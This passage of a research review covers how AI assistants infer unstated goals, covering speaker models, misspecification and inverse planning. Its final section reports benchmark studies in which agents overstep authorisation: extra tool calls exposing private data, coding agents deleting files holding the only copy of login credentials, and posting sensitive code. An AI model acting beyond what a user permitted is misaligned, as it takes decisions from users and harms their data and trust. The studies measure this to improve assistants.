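People sometimes leave a goal out of an instruction because they are wrong about what the assistant will do. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, imagine a user who wants to pay the rent by credit card at the end of the month. The user tells a bank's chatbot only to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule that payment. The chatbot does pay the rent, but it pays at once from the user's current account, which triggers overdraft fees.

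In November 2026, the researchers tested whether language models could infer such unstated goals from formal descriptions of the situation. Each problem gave the model the real starting conditions, the conditions the person mistakenly assumed, the plan the person expected the robot to carry out, and some of the person's goals. The model had to list all the person's goals. The test had 100 problems in each of five standard planning domains, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages.

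None of the models asked a question unless the prompt told them to. In a second experiment, the models first wrote questions, and another language model that knew the person's goals answered them. The table shows the share of unstated goals that two of the models found with and without these answers, using otherwise identical prompts.

| Domain | Gemma-4-26B alone | Gemma with answers | Qwen3.5-27B alone | Qwen with answers |
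|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 33% | 66% | 44% | 47% |
| Making snacks | 49% | 55% | 52% | 48% |
| Delivering packages | 37% | 52% | 66% | 57% |
| Exploring with rovers | 48% | 60% | 75% | 70% |
| Pointing satellites | 30% | 37% | 55% | 51% |

The answers helped Gemma in every domain but made Qwen, the stronger model, slightly worse in four of the five. They also led both models to invent goals more often. The share of responses with at least one goal the person didn't have rose from 17% to 33% for Gemma and from 11% to more than a third for Qwen. Gemma found more of the unstated goals, but because it also invented some, it often didn't get the whole list right. Its share of fully correct lists rose from 13% to 42% for the blocks but hardly changed in the other domains.

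Some of this is due to the quality of the answers. The model playing the person sometimes listed the goals outright, which left nothing to infer, and sometimes gave false information, such as that the robot's incomplete list of goals was complete. Real users might give better or worse answers.

The experiment doesn't show whether the formal descriptions helped, because the models always had them. It also lacks an obvious baseline, an inverse planning program run on the same problems. The person's plan was the shortest way to achieve their real goals, given what they believed, so such a program could check which sets of goals would make that plan sensible. Including one would have compared explicit interpretation with the models' learned interpretation, given the same information.

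### Training a fast model to imitate a slow one

Many of these methods make each response slower. Reranking 100 captions, for example, requires writing and scoring all of them. *Amortisation* moves this work into training. Developers run the slow method on many examples, then train a model to produce the same results directly. The trained model answers in one pass, so the computation spent on the slow method is spread over every later use.

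Andreas and Klein tried this by training a network on captions from their reranking system. The network saw both scenes and wrote one caption. People chose the right scene 69% of the time with its captions, compared with 83% for the reranking system and 66% for the original captioning model, so the fast network lost most of the benefit of reranking. It did worst when the scenes differed by only one object. People were then right 44% of the time, compared with 64% for the reranking system and 50% for the original model, and guessing would also give 50%. Andreas and Klein suggest that the network may have been too simple or its training examples too easy. Most of the training pairs differed in obvious ways, so the network rarely saw a case where careful wording mattered.

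In the building navigation study, Fried and colleagues also used their speaker model during training. They generated directions for 178,000 new routes with it and trained the follower on them, which raised success in unfamiliar buildings from 19.9% to 24.6%. Using the speaker model to choose routes, without the extra training, raised success to 34.5%, although part of that gain came from the search. This training isn't quite amortisation, since the follower learned from the speaker model's sentences and not from the full reranking system's choices. But the results also suggest that a speaker model can be more useful for checking a particular decision than for producing training data.

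Amortisation can work much better than this, as it did for MindZero's small models, which learned to imitate inverse planning. But it always gives developers less control. In a reranking system, a developer can change w, add a candidate or replace the speaker model and see the effect at once, whereas an amortised model has to be retrained to make the same changes.

### Whether stronger models still benefit

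The controlled reranking experiments show that a speaker model can improve a follower, but they used small networks from 2017 and 2018. Modern language models are trained on far more examples of people interpreting each other, so they may already have learned much of what the speaker model added.

Language models also make the full rational speech act calculation easier to run, because they can supply the alternative utterances, which the theory doesn't specify. *(RSA)^2* (2025), which deals with figurative language, cuts a story off just before a character speaks and has a language model write 50 other things the character might have said. The probability the model assigns to each remark is used as its prior. This saves a developer from writing the list by hand, but the interpretation now depends on the model's remarks and probabilities.

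*On the Same Wavelength?* tested the calculation on its game of clues about numbers on a scale. The language model acted as the literal listener and wrote one alternative clue for each possible number. From these, the researchers calculated a pragmatic speaker and then a pragmatic listener, with α = 1. This didn't significantly improve how accurately the models guessed the number, and trying more alternatives didn't help. The calculation did make the spread of guesses more like people's when the models answered directly, but not when they reasoned step by step first. It could also make good guesses worse. If a clue pointed to one end of the scale and most of the alternatives did too, the pragmatic listener became less sure of the extreme value.

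The same study found clear gains when models gave clues and used a simulated listener to choose among them. Fried and colleagues' older experiments with hallway and object tasks show a similar difference. Reranking improved the system's understanding of instructions by 0 to 11 percentage points, but when the system wrote instructions for people, reranking raised the share they carried out correctly by 12 to 46 points. An assistant might therefore gain more from predicting how a user will understand its questions than from separately calculating what the user meant.

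One likely reason for this difference is that a follower learns from instructions written by people who already expected a sensible listener. Imitating how people respond to those instructions teaches it some pragmatics without a separate speaker model. Pragmatics learned this way is less reliable when the situation changes. OpenAI's o3 matched an explicit inverse planning program on ordinary mazes but fell behind when the rules about keys changed.

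Nobody has yet shown how much an explicit intention stage adds to current models' understanding of requests. Hosseynzadeh and colleagues say that separating the effects of reasoning and enrichment would take a factorial design, which tests every combination of the two. Such a study would need to run the same model with and without the intention stage, and let the version without it reason for just as long.

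Adding structure can make a system easier to understand as well as more accurate. Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, argue that developers should build systems of several language models around established theories, including the rational speech act model, partly because people can then see what each component is for. For example, at level 3 of HandMeThat, Wan and colleagues' small FISER model identified the right object 76.5% of the time but completed only 52.3% of the tasks, which suggests that some tasks failed after the model had understood the request. An assistant with a similar stage for interpreting requests could write "the user wants the old invoices deleted" before touching any files, giving the user a chance to correct it.

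## What happens when the model of the speaker is wrong

A speaker model may not fit the person who is speaking. Suppose the user with three folders picks at random among the single words that are true of the folder they want deleted. They would then say "old" half the time whether they meant the old photos or the old invoices, so hearing "old" leaves each folder at 0.50. An assistant that assumes α = 4 still gives the old invoices a probability of 17/19, or 0.89. With the earlier penalty of 20 for a wrong deletion, it expects to lose about 2.1 by deleting them, which is less than the 3 it would lose by asking, but the true expected loss from deleting them is 10.

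This is *misspecification*, a mismatch between the assistant's speaker model and how the person really speaks or acts. The opposite mismatch does less damage. If the user chooses words carefully (α = 4) and the assistant assumes they don't, it asks an unnecessary question and loses 3, whereas deleting would have lost 2.1. The table gives the average loss per instruction across all three folders and all four words.

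| | Careful user | Careless user |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant expects a careful user | 0.78 | 6.67 |
| Assistant expects a careless user | 1.12 | 2.00 |

### Which mistake is safer

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that the order of these four losses is no accident. In their terms, a *literal* person simply pursues a goal, while a *pedagogic* person also tries to make the goal clear to a robot that expects literal people. A literal robot assumes that people are literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that they are pedagogic. If U is the payoff that a person and a robot achieve together, the proof takes three lines:

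U(pedagogic person, pedagogic robot) ≥ U(pedagogic person, literal robot), because the pedagogic robot is the best response to a pedagogic person.

U(pedagogic person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, literal robot), because teaching a literal robot works at least as well as ignoring it.

U(literal person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, pedagogic robot), because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person.

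The last two lines together show that a literal robot with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person. The proof assumes that the person and the robot have the same payoff, and that each robot does as well as possible with the kind of person it expects. The person can be irrational in any way, as long as their teaching is no worse than not teaching.

The theorem compares the two mismatches, but it doesn't show that a literal robot is always better, because that depends on how many users are careful. In the folder example, expecting careful users lowers the loss per instruction by 0.33 when they are careful and raises it by 4.67 when they aren't, which is 14 times as much. The assumption therefore reduces the overall loss only if more than 14 in 15 users are careful.

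If the penalty for a wrong deletion is only 4, an assistant that expects careless users stops asking and picks one of the two possible folders. Both assistants then lose an average of 1.33 with careless users, and the assistant that expects careful users does better with careful ones. At higher stakes, most of the loss came from not asking a question, and much less came from preferring the wrong folder.

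### When people were trying to teach

Milli and Dragan give a simple example of how a pedagogic robot can conclude too much. A robot tries to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed by watching someone walk to a destination. A literal person who knows that it is allowed is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person would take the grass to show that it is fine. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand and the person takes the pavement, a literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, lowers the probability that grass is allowed to 1/3. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is pedagogic, rules it out. If grass is allowed and the person just happened to prefer the pavement, the pedagogic robot has learned a false rule.

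The human demonstrations came from 60 participants in an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues. Each participant moved through a grid to a goal worth 10 points. The tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost the participant 2 points, which made eight possible sets of rules. One group earned points only for their own moves. The teaching group knew that another person would watch their route, apply its lessons to a different grid and earn them a bonus. They were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles.

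The robots had to guess the rules from these routes. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with the first group than the literal robot did with the teaching group. The theorem also predicts that a pedagogic robot will do best when people teach, but with the teaching group it was slightly, though not significantly, less accurate than the literal robot. In simulations where the teachers followed the model exactly, the pedagogic robot was more accurate, so the problem was how real teachers differed from the model.

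Some people in the teaching group behaved much like people who weren't teaching. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the non-teaching group, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed the teaching model 70% of the time, the pedagogic robot's accuracy dropped to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, because the pedagogic robot would still have been ahead at 90%. The rest must come from differences that neither model describes.

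The experiment was small, and the participants were teaching another person, not a robot. The experiment also scored only each robot's best guess, not how accurate its uncertainty estimates were.

### Better predictions, worse inferences

Giving the robot a more accurate model of teachers does not necessarily improve its guesses. Milli and Dragan tried a mixture in which each action comes from the teaching model with some probability and from the literal model otherwise. An even mixture fitted the teaching group far better than either model alone, but a robot that used the mixture was no better at guessing the rules.

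Part of the reason may be that predicting what people do and inferring what they want are different tasks. Milli and Dragan show this with nine observations of two hidden goals and three behaviours. In the table, folders and words replace their symbols. Model A and Model B each give the probability that a user with a given goal says a given word.

| What the user wants deleted | Word | Times observed | Model A | Model B |
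|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | "photos" | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Photos | "old" | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Invoices | "old" | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Invoices | "invoices" | 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model A predicts the words better. It gives the nine observations a combined probability of (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, or 0.0033, which is four times Model B's figure of (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵.

Now let each model infer the goals from the words, starting from equal priors. "Photos" and "invoices" give the goal away under both models, so only the three uses of "old" matter. Model A makes the two goals equally likely each time, so it gives the three true goals a combined probability of (1/2)³, or 0.125. Model B puts invoices at 2/3, which is right twice and wrong once, for a combined probability of (2/3)² × 1/3, or 0.148. Model B is therefore better at inferring goals. (The paper prints the exponent on 2/3 as 3, which would reverse the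 result, but only two of the three users who said "old" wanted the invoices deleted.)

Model A matches the observed word frequencies exactly, so its error must come from the prior. Six of the nine users wanted invoices deleted, and with a prior of 2/3 for invoices, Model A would also have reached 0.148. Model B overestimates how often these users say "old", and that error happens to offset the error in the prior. A developer who corrected only the speaker model would make the assistant worse. Testing whether the whole system recovers people's goals is safer, although it requires examples where someone has recorded the true goal.

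### What behaviour alone can't settle

An assistant might instead assume nothing about how people choose, and try to learn both their goals and their way of choosing from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this can't work. They call the rule that turns a person's goals into actions a *planner*, and show that any behaviour fits any set of goals, given a suitable planner.

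The softmax rule has a simple version of this problem. It depends on β times each option's value, so reversing the signs of β and every value leaves the probabilities unchanged. A user who regularly deletes photos may want them gone and choose well, may want to keep them and reliably choose the worst option, or may have no wishes and just delete photos. More observation doesn't distinguish these cases, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even for an assistant that can already predict everything the person will do.

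Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the wishes, and find that this preference doesn't resolve the ambiguity. The reversed explanation is about as simple as the true one, since it needs little more than two minus signs. The explanation with no wishes is simpler than a realistic account of someone's biases. These conclusions depend on the programming language used, and the argument covers only "reasonable" languages, a term with no agreed definition.

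The solution is to assume something that behaviour can't prove, such as that people usually choose what serves their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and point out that people must share some, because they often agree about who is being irrational. Every speaker model in the rational speech act family includes one by requiring α to be positive. This assumption is sensible, and the theorem gives no reason to drop it, but a developer can't confirm it by collecting more data. Asking the user doesn't avoid the problem either, since an answer helps only if the assistant assumes that people tend to answer truthfully.

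### How far small errors spread

An assistant's model of the person will be somewhat wrong. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares the harm that people's irrationality does to inference about their goals with the harm from misunderstanding that irrationality. In one example, a short-sighted person in a grid heads for a reward at the bottom because a better one at the top is too far away for them to consider. A robot that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the bottom reward can't be much worse than the top one. Across random problems and a driving task, using the wrong model of the person hurt inference far more than the irrationality did. Some kinds of irrationality even helped when the robot knew which kind the person had.

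*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that, in the worst case, the inferred reward can be badly wrong even when a person behaves almost exactly as the model predicts. The proof applies to problems with continuous actions and relies on an unlikely coincidence, in which the person departs from the model at precisely the actions the robot observes.

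Hong and colleagues also give a condition that rules such cases out. Roughly, raising the reward for an option must never make a person who already prefers it switch to another. Under the formal version, called strong log-concavity, the average squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the average error in the model of the person, so improving the model lowers the limit on the error in the reward. They also describe a simple navigation problem that violates the condition.

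In one experiment, ten people played a game in which they tried to land a spacecraft, and a robot had to infer where the landing pad was. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The robot's error shrank as its model of the players moved from a near-perfect pilot towards a realistic imitation of them. There was no sign that a small mistake in the model caused a large one in the robot's answer. This is encouraging, but the robot had only one number to infer, and the imitation was a single model of all ten players.

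Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much less optimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues' measure of the distance between reward functions is misleading, because two functions whose values are all tiny can be nearly equal and still rank every course of action in opposite orders. Using a measure based on those rankings, Skalse and Abate find that the usual models can't guarantee a good inference if they are even slightly wrong about how much people discount the future or what people's actions will lead to.

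A small error in the assumed discount rate can lead to a large error in the inferred reward function. For example, a reward function might give a bonus of 90 for entering a room and, one step later, a fine of 100 for leaving it. For someone who discounts the future by 10% per step, the fine counts as 90 in advance and cancels the bonus, so neither affects what they do. For someone who discounts by 9%, the fine counts as 91, which leaves a loss of 1, or a loss of a million if the bonus and fine are both a million times larger. A robot that assumes 10% can therefore explain a person's behaviour perfectly with a reward function that is absurd for the person's real rate of 9%.

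Skalse and Abate also report that a wrong β does no harm when the robot knows how often the person takes every action in every situation and only has to rank courses of action correctly. Doubling β has the same effect on behaviour as doubling every reward, which doesn't change the ranking. This is consistent with the folder example, because an assistant that has heard one word must decide how confident to be, and α directly affects that. The result also requires a model that allows for mistakes. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a model in which people always act optimally isn't robust to any kind of misspecification.

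These results concern guarantees, so they show what could go wrong but not how often it does. Few people have wishes like the giant bonus and fine. Skalse and Abate suggest that a developer might avoid some of the problems by excluding strange reward functions, but warn that this works only if the person's real reward function isn't excluded too.

### When the real goal isn't on the list

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the goals the assistant considers. If the real goal isn't one of them, the others share its probability, and the assistant can become very confident of something false.

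In the corridor example, suppose the person is heading for a window beyond the coffee machine, and the assistant knows only about the machine and the printer. At β = 1, the person's three steps to the left make the assistant 99.8% sure of coffee. The person then walks past the machine. Both known goals are now behind the person, so further steps count equally against each, and the assistant stays almost certain of coffee while the person walks away from it.

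One remedy is to add a hypothesis called "something else". Suppose it starts at 5%, and that a person with an unknown goal is equally likely to step left or right. When the person reaches the coffee machine, the probability of "something else" has fallen to 2%, because getting coffee explains the steps better. It rises to 59% by the fourth step past the machine. The extra hypothesis therefore works slowly, and only once the person does something that no listed goal explains. An instruction like "Delete the old one" may never provide such evidence. If the user means a folder on another disk, "old" fits the two folders the assistant knows about just as well.

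Systems that write their own hypotheses are less likely to leave out the real goal, but they have to decide when to commit to one. Zhang and colleagues point out that an assistant has to settle on a goal early enough to be useful, but can lose a lot if it helps with the wrong one and then has to change course.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that assistance games represent uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether the person has one. For example, a user clearing a disk may have no preference about the old photos until they look through them. A posterior of 60% for "delete" and 40% for "keep" would describe that user badly, because there isn't yet a preference for the assistant to discover. The paper also notes that an assistant can change the circumstances in which it learned someone's preferences, so the preferences it inferred may no longer apply.

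### Learning what kind of speaker someone is

If users differ, an assistant can also infer what kind of speaker each user is. An assistant that thinks the user is equally likely to be careful (α = 4) or careless (α = 0) gives the old invoices a probability of 0.64 when it hears "old", so it asks. It deletes without asking only if it is more than 93% sure that the user is careful. This is the same threshold of 14 in 15 as before, but the assistant can now decide separately for each user. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' maze robot does something similar when it estimates β.

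A correction is evidence about the speaker as well as about which folder they meant. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure that the user is careful, hears "old" and deletes the invoices, and the user replies that they meant the photos. A careful user would say "old" for the photos only one time in 17, while a careless one would say it half the time. The probability that the user is careful falls to 69%, so the assistant will ask which folder the user means the next time it hears "old". It will keep asking until the user has called the photos "photos" about three times. If the user doesn't notice the mistake, they won't correct it, and the assistant won't make this update.

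People adjust to speakers in a similar way. Listeners who hear "the big..." usually look towards a big object that has a smaller counterpart. Eye-tracking studies suggest that the strength of this tendency depends on how competently the speaker uses such words, according to Ryskin, Kurumada and Brown-Schmidt (2019). Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2025), in *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, found that people are more likely to take a message literally if they think it comes from a child rather than an adult.

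Listeners can also learn this from experience. Naszádi, Mayn and colleagues, in *Listeners Adapt to Speakers' Pragmatic Competence*, had 96 people play a game like the folder example, with coloured shapes in place of folders. Each participant played with a pragmatic speaker and with one who chose any true message at random, and saw the intended object after every message. Participants mostly chose the pragmatic interpretation with both speakers, but their confidence in it rose over time with the pragmatic speaker and fell with the random one.

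The participants were right not to adapt their choices, because the best guess was the same for both speakers and only its reliability differed. In this game the pragmatic target had only one true message available and its rival had two, so even the random speaker meant the target two times out of three. With the folder penalties, a probability of two-thirds would be a reason to ask. The participants couldn't ask, so the study doesn't show whether their lower confidence would have led them to.

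Mayn found that some people didn't change their interpretations at all, and her model suggests that others carried expectations from one speaker over to the next. Similarly, in Bila and colleagues' block-building game, Gemini 2.5 Pro never fully regained its trust after a reliable speaker replaced an unreliable one. An assistant with several users would need to keep separate estimates for each user.

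These findings seem to conflict with Milli and Dragan, who say it made no difference whether their robot estimated how pedagogic each person was, but the studies are hard to compare. The robot's mixture used one setting for everybody in the results they show, and the robot never found out whether its earlier guesses were right. Naszádi and colleagues' participants got feedback after every message, but the study measured their confidence, not whether adapting led to fewer mistakes. Milli and Dragan's 2019 result is therefore good evidence that a better average model of users wouldn't help much, but it provides little evidence about an assistant that learns from each user's corrections.

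Adaptation also works only for differences the model includes. If a user says "old" for whichever folder they opened last, changing α won't capture the habit, because α only represents how careful the user is. *More Than Irrational* (2025) goes further with an assistant that estimates each person's cognitive limits and current beliefs while they work, and weighs the benefits of stepping in against the drawbacks. But the designers still have to decide in advance which limits people might have.

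### Returning to the literal reading

When an assistant can't tell whether a speaker is literal, Milli and Dragan's results favour assuming that they are. In the folder example, the drawback is that the assistant occasionally asks an unnecessary question.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* argues that a pedagogic robot is easier to control than a literal one, even if its model of the person isn't accurate. In the paper's task with two shapes, a literal robot that starts out more than two-thirds sure that the person wants the second shape will build it whatever the person does. With a pedagogic robot, the person can always signal the first shape by placing a block at the side and the second by placing one on top.

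Milli and Dragan's ranking still applies to this task. Suppose a quarter of people want the first shape and the robot knows it. A literal robot always builds the second shape, so it is wrong 25% of the time, both with literal people and with people who use the signals. A pedagogic robot is never wrong with people who use the signals. But literal people who want the second shape have no reason to avoid the side, so they put their block there half the time and get the first shape. This makes the pedagogic robot wrong 37.5% of the time with literal people. It is easier to correct than the literal robot for someone who has worked out how it reacts, but less reliable for someone who hasn't. The paper tested its method only in simulation, so it doesn't show how quickly people would work this out.

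The choice is less stark when people can talk, since a user who finds that "old" is ambiguous can say "photos". Milli and Dragan suggest putting more effort into making robots easy to teach, instead of making them infer more from what people do. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz, 2024) gives some support for this. In its simulations of language learning, learners did better with explicit, literal language whatever their own level of reasoning. An assistant could encourage such language by telling the user that "old" fits two folders and giving a name for each.

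## When inferred intent goes beyond what the user authorised

An assistant can understand what a user wants and still act without permission. Suppose a user says, "Free up some space, but check with me before you delete any photos." The assistant finds 300 blurred duplicates and is 97% sure that the user would want them gone. With the penalties from the folder example, deleting them has an expected loss of 0.6 (3% of 20), while asking has a loss of 3, so the assistant deletes them without asking. It disobeys the user whenever it does this, including the 97% of cases in which the user did want the photos gone.

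The calculation goes wrong because it uses the instruction only as evidence of the user's goal, when the instruction is also a grant of limited permission. A user who says "check with me" is reserving the decision about the duplicates. The phrase is almost no evidence of whether they want the duplicates, since people who want to delete them might say it as readily as people who want to keep them.

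The *authorised scope* is the set of actions the user has permitted, in words or by clear implication. *Overreach* means acting on an inferred wish beyond that scope, or with more confidence than the evidence supports. A wrong speaker model leads to overconfidence, but an assistant with a perfect one can still act outside the authorised scope.

### Wanting something and permitting it

People sometimes permit things they don't want. A user who would rather keep some old photos might still tell a colleague who shares the disk to delete them. A user may also want something done without having authorised anyone to do it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical user, Emily, who asks an assistant to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The assistant makes the list, but it also archives several threads and deletes a few messages.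 Emily didn't need any of them, but she didn't get to decide, and she can no longer assume that it is safe to ask for suggestions.

The paper compares this to the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others. The American Law Institute's definition requires that the person giving the authority "manifests assent" to the arrangement and keeps control of it. If Emily has kept a wish to herself, she has not manifested assent, even if the wish is easy to guess.

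In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, who led the work on CLIPS, and colleagues argue more broadly that developers should align an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and not simply with one person's preferences. They propose that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. A bookkeeper already works in roughly this way. She may know that a client would love a lower tax bill, but she doesn't move the client's money abroad without being told to, because that isn't part of her job. To do her job well, she still needs to infer what the client wants, but her role limits how she may act on it. This approach is harder to apply to general-purpose assistants because their norms are still being worked out, while those for bookkeepers are long established.

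### Writing permission into the goal

A defender of the formal models can reply that the models can handle this without a new theory. A reward function can score how something happens as well as the result, so a developer can include a penalty for deleting photos without checking. If the penalty is 5, deleting the duplicates has an expected loss of 5.6, and the assistant asks first because asking still has a loss of only 3.

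The reply is correct, but it works only if the penalty is large enough. With a penalty of 2, the expected loss from deleting is 2.6 and the assistant doesn't ask. Even with a penalty of 5, the assistant stops asking when the user is in a meeting and the loss from an interruption would be 10. Someone who says "check with me" probably wants to be asked even when they're busy. A developer can avoid choosing a number by making permission a constraint, so that the assistant first discards every action the user hasn't permitted and then picks the best of the rest.

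The assistant also has to know what the limit covers. Suppose it finds some old screenshots, is again 97% sure the user would want them gone, and thinks there is a 40% chance the user would count them as photos. The expected penalty is only 2, the total is 2.6, and the assistant deletes them. A constraint doesn't remove this problem, because the assistant must decide whether a screenshot is a photo before it can apply the constraint.

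Finally, the assistant must infer permission from what the user has communicated, not from what the user would probably agree to. If the assistant is 97% confident that the user would agree, and treats likely approval as permission, it will also be 97% confident that the user has agreed. The expected penalty then falls to 0.15, and the assistant deletes the duplicates as it did before the developer added the penalty.

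A model can easily leave out permission, as CLIPS does. Its goals are gems and its speaker describes parts of a plan, such as "unlock the red door", so it cannot represent an instruction like "don't use the blue key".

### How a low threshold leads to extra actions

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OVERACT*, offer a simple account of why assistants do more than people ask. They study assistants that can call *tools*, which are functions for doing things like fetching a bank balance or a list of prescriptions. For each tool, the assistant has some estimate, θ, of the probability that the request requires it. An unnecessary call has one cost and leaving out a necessary call has another, so the expected costs are:

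Expected cost of calling = (1 − θ) × cost of excess

Expected cost of not calling = θ × cost of omission

The assistant should call the tool when not calling it has the higher expected cost. Rearranging gives a threshold:

Call the tool if θ > 1 / (1 + r), where r = cost of omission / cost of excess

If leaving something out seems as bad as looking up something unnecessary, r is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. If it seems nine times as bad, r is 9 and the threshold falls to 0.1. Preference training could plausibly produce a high r, because raters are more likely to notice a missing figure than an unnecessary look-up.

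In one of the paper's examples, a user tells a banking assistant, "Give me an update on my finances." The assistant fetches the current account balance, along with the savings balance, recent transactions, bank cards and full account details, which include the user's address and part of their social security number. Suppose it had estimated the probability that each extra tool was necessary as 0.45 for savings, 0.35 for transactions, 0.15 for cards, 0.12 for account details and 0.04 for the list of people the user pays. At r = 9 it would make only the four extra calls it actually made, and at r = 1 it would make none.

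The formula has no term for permission, so a 12% chance of being useful is enough for the assistant to open a file containing someone's address. The formula also makes vague requests riskier because they make more tools look relevant, so more tools pass the threshold, even though a user who gives few details may not have permitted much. Some vague requests, such as "Just sort out my trip", do give the assistant broad permission, but the formula would treat them the same as those that don't.

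The researchers tested seven models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi families on 720 requests about private matters such as banking and health. Each request came in precise, moderate and vague versions that needed the same tools. The models called almost exactly the right number of tools for precise requests, but 2.7 times as many as necessary for vague ones. Across all three versions, the models' averages ranged from 1.18 times the necessary number for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 times for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. DeepSeek-v3 also missed about a fifth of the necessary tools, so its low average doesn't mean it was especially careful.

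Changing how randomly the models chose their words made no clear difference, so the extra tool calls weren't just random slips. In another test, two Qwen models reasoned in writing before they acted. In 31.5% of these runs, the models listed related things the user might also need. In those runs they called about four times as many tools as necessary, compared with 1.07 times in the others. This is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if guessing what else the user wanted led the models to make extra calls.

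The 2.7-fold excess depends on a strict definition of what is necessary. Annotators counted only the tools that the user's literal words required, so for "Give me an update on my finances" they counted only the current account balance. Many people would expect to hear about their savings too. Zhang, Wan and colleagues acknowledge that this literal scope may differ from what users prefer and from what an organisation's rules allow.

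People asked to imagine having made the requests also judged 340 of the extra calls. They rated 71% as unwanted, 17% as neutral and 12% as welcome. The unwanted share was 93% for precise requests and 64% for vague ones. The benchmark therefore overstates how often the models did something users would mind, though most of the extra calls were unwanted. The ratings measure what people wanted, not what they had authorised, so even a welcome call may have been unauthorised.

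### When the user doesn't state the limit

Overreach can do more damage when an assistant can change things as well as look them up. *Coding agents*, for example, run commands and edit files on a programmer's computer. In one scenario from *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks the agent to tidy up a folder of five files. Two are junk, two belong to the project, and one is an old settings file with the only copy of the login details for a live system. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model, deleted all five.

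The researchers prepared two versions of each of 76 such requests. One included a statement of what the user consented to, and the other omitted it but was otherwise identical. The table shows how often Claude Code overreached with three models.

| Model used in Claude Code | With consent statement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

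Removing the statement raised the rate by 12 to 17 percentage points. However, the researchers had picked these scenarios by hand, and the average effect may be much smaller. When they also varied the wording, files and other features at random, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 points to 2.6.

The low rates in the first column show that the agents nearly always obeyed limits spelled out in the request. The duplicate photos example shows that a confident guess can in principle outweigh a stated limit, but these agents had far more trouble with limits they had to infer.

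The study also compared four *agent frameworks*, the software that connects a model to files and commands and controls when the model stops to consult the user. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overreached in 0.2–4.5% of runs with three models, compared with 5.4–27.7% for Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, found the opposite ranking. In its 10,000 tests with four frameworks and five models, OpenHands did worst by a wide margin, which weakens the apparent evidence for asking first. The table compares the two studies' results for Sonnet 4.6.

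| Framework | *Overeager Coding Agents* | *SNARE* |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

The later study focused on the kinds of scenario most likely to cause overreach, and it added wording or files that nudged the agents towards it. It also counted a run as overreach if the agent added or deleted any file without being asked, even if the user wouldn't have minded, so some of OpenHands's high rate may reflect stray files rather than serious breaches. In both studies, the choice of framework mattered more than the choice of model, but their results for OpenHands differ so much that neither study is good evidence that asking before continuing prevents overreach.

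### Finishing the job and overstepping anyway

Emily's example comes from the paper that introduced AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks based on 44 real cases in which an assistant exceeded its instructions. For each task, the researchers specified what counted as finishing it and which actions exceeded the user's permission. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. One agent found the right fix but also used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

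Zhang, Li and colleagues tested four models in three frameworks, at low and high reasoning effort. The agents took unauthorised actions in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one configuration to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in another. Among runs that completed the task, 19.1% included an unauthorised action, so completing the task did not indicate that the agent had stayed within its limits.

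More reasoning barely changed the overall rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. This may be because reasoning helps an agent work out what the user wants and how to achieve it, but the agent can't tell from either whether the user has given permission.

The researchers also compared pairs of tasks that differed in one respect. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when doing so would directly harm someone's safety or privacy and in 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that was not significant. If the agents were weighing the harm from overstepping as in the threshold formula, they should have overstepped much less often when harm was likely. Ordinary pressures led to more overreach (23.5%) than malicious instructions planted in the agents' surroundings (17.6%), so protecting agents from attackers would leave much of the problem unsolved.

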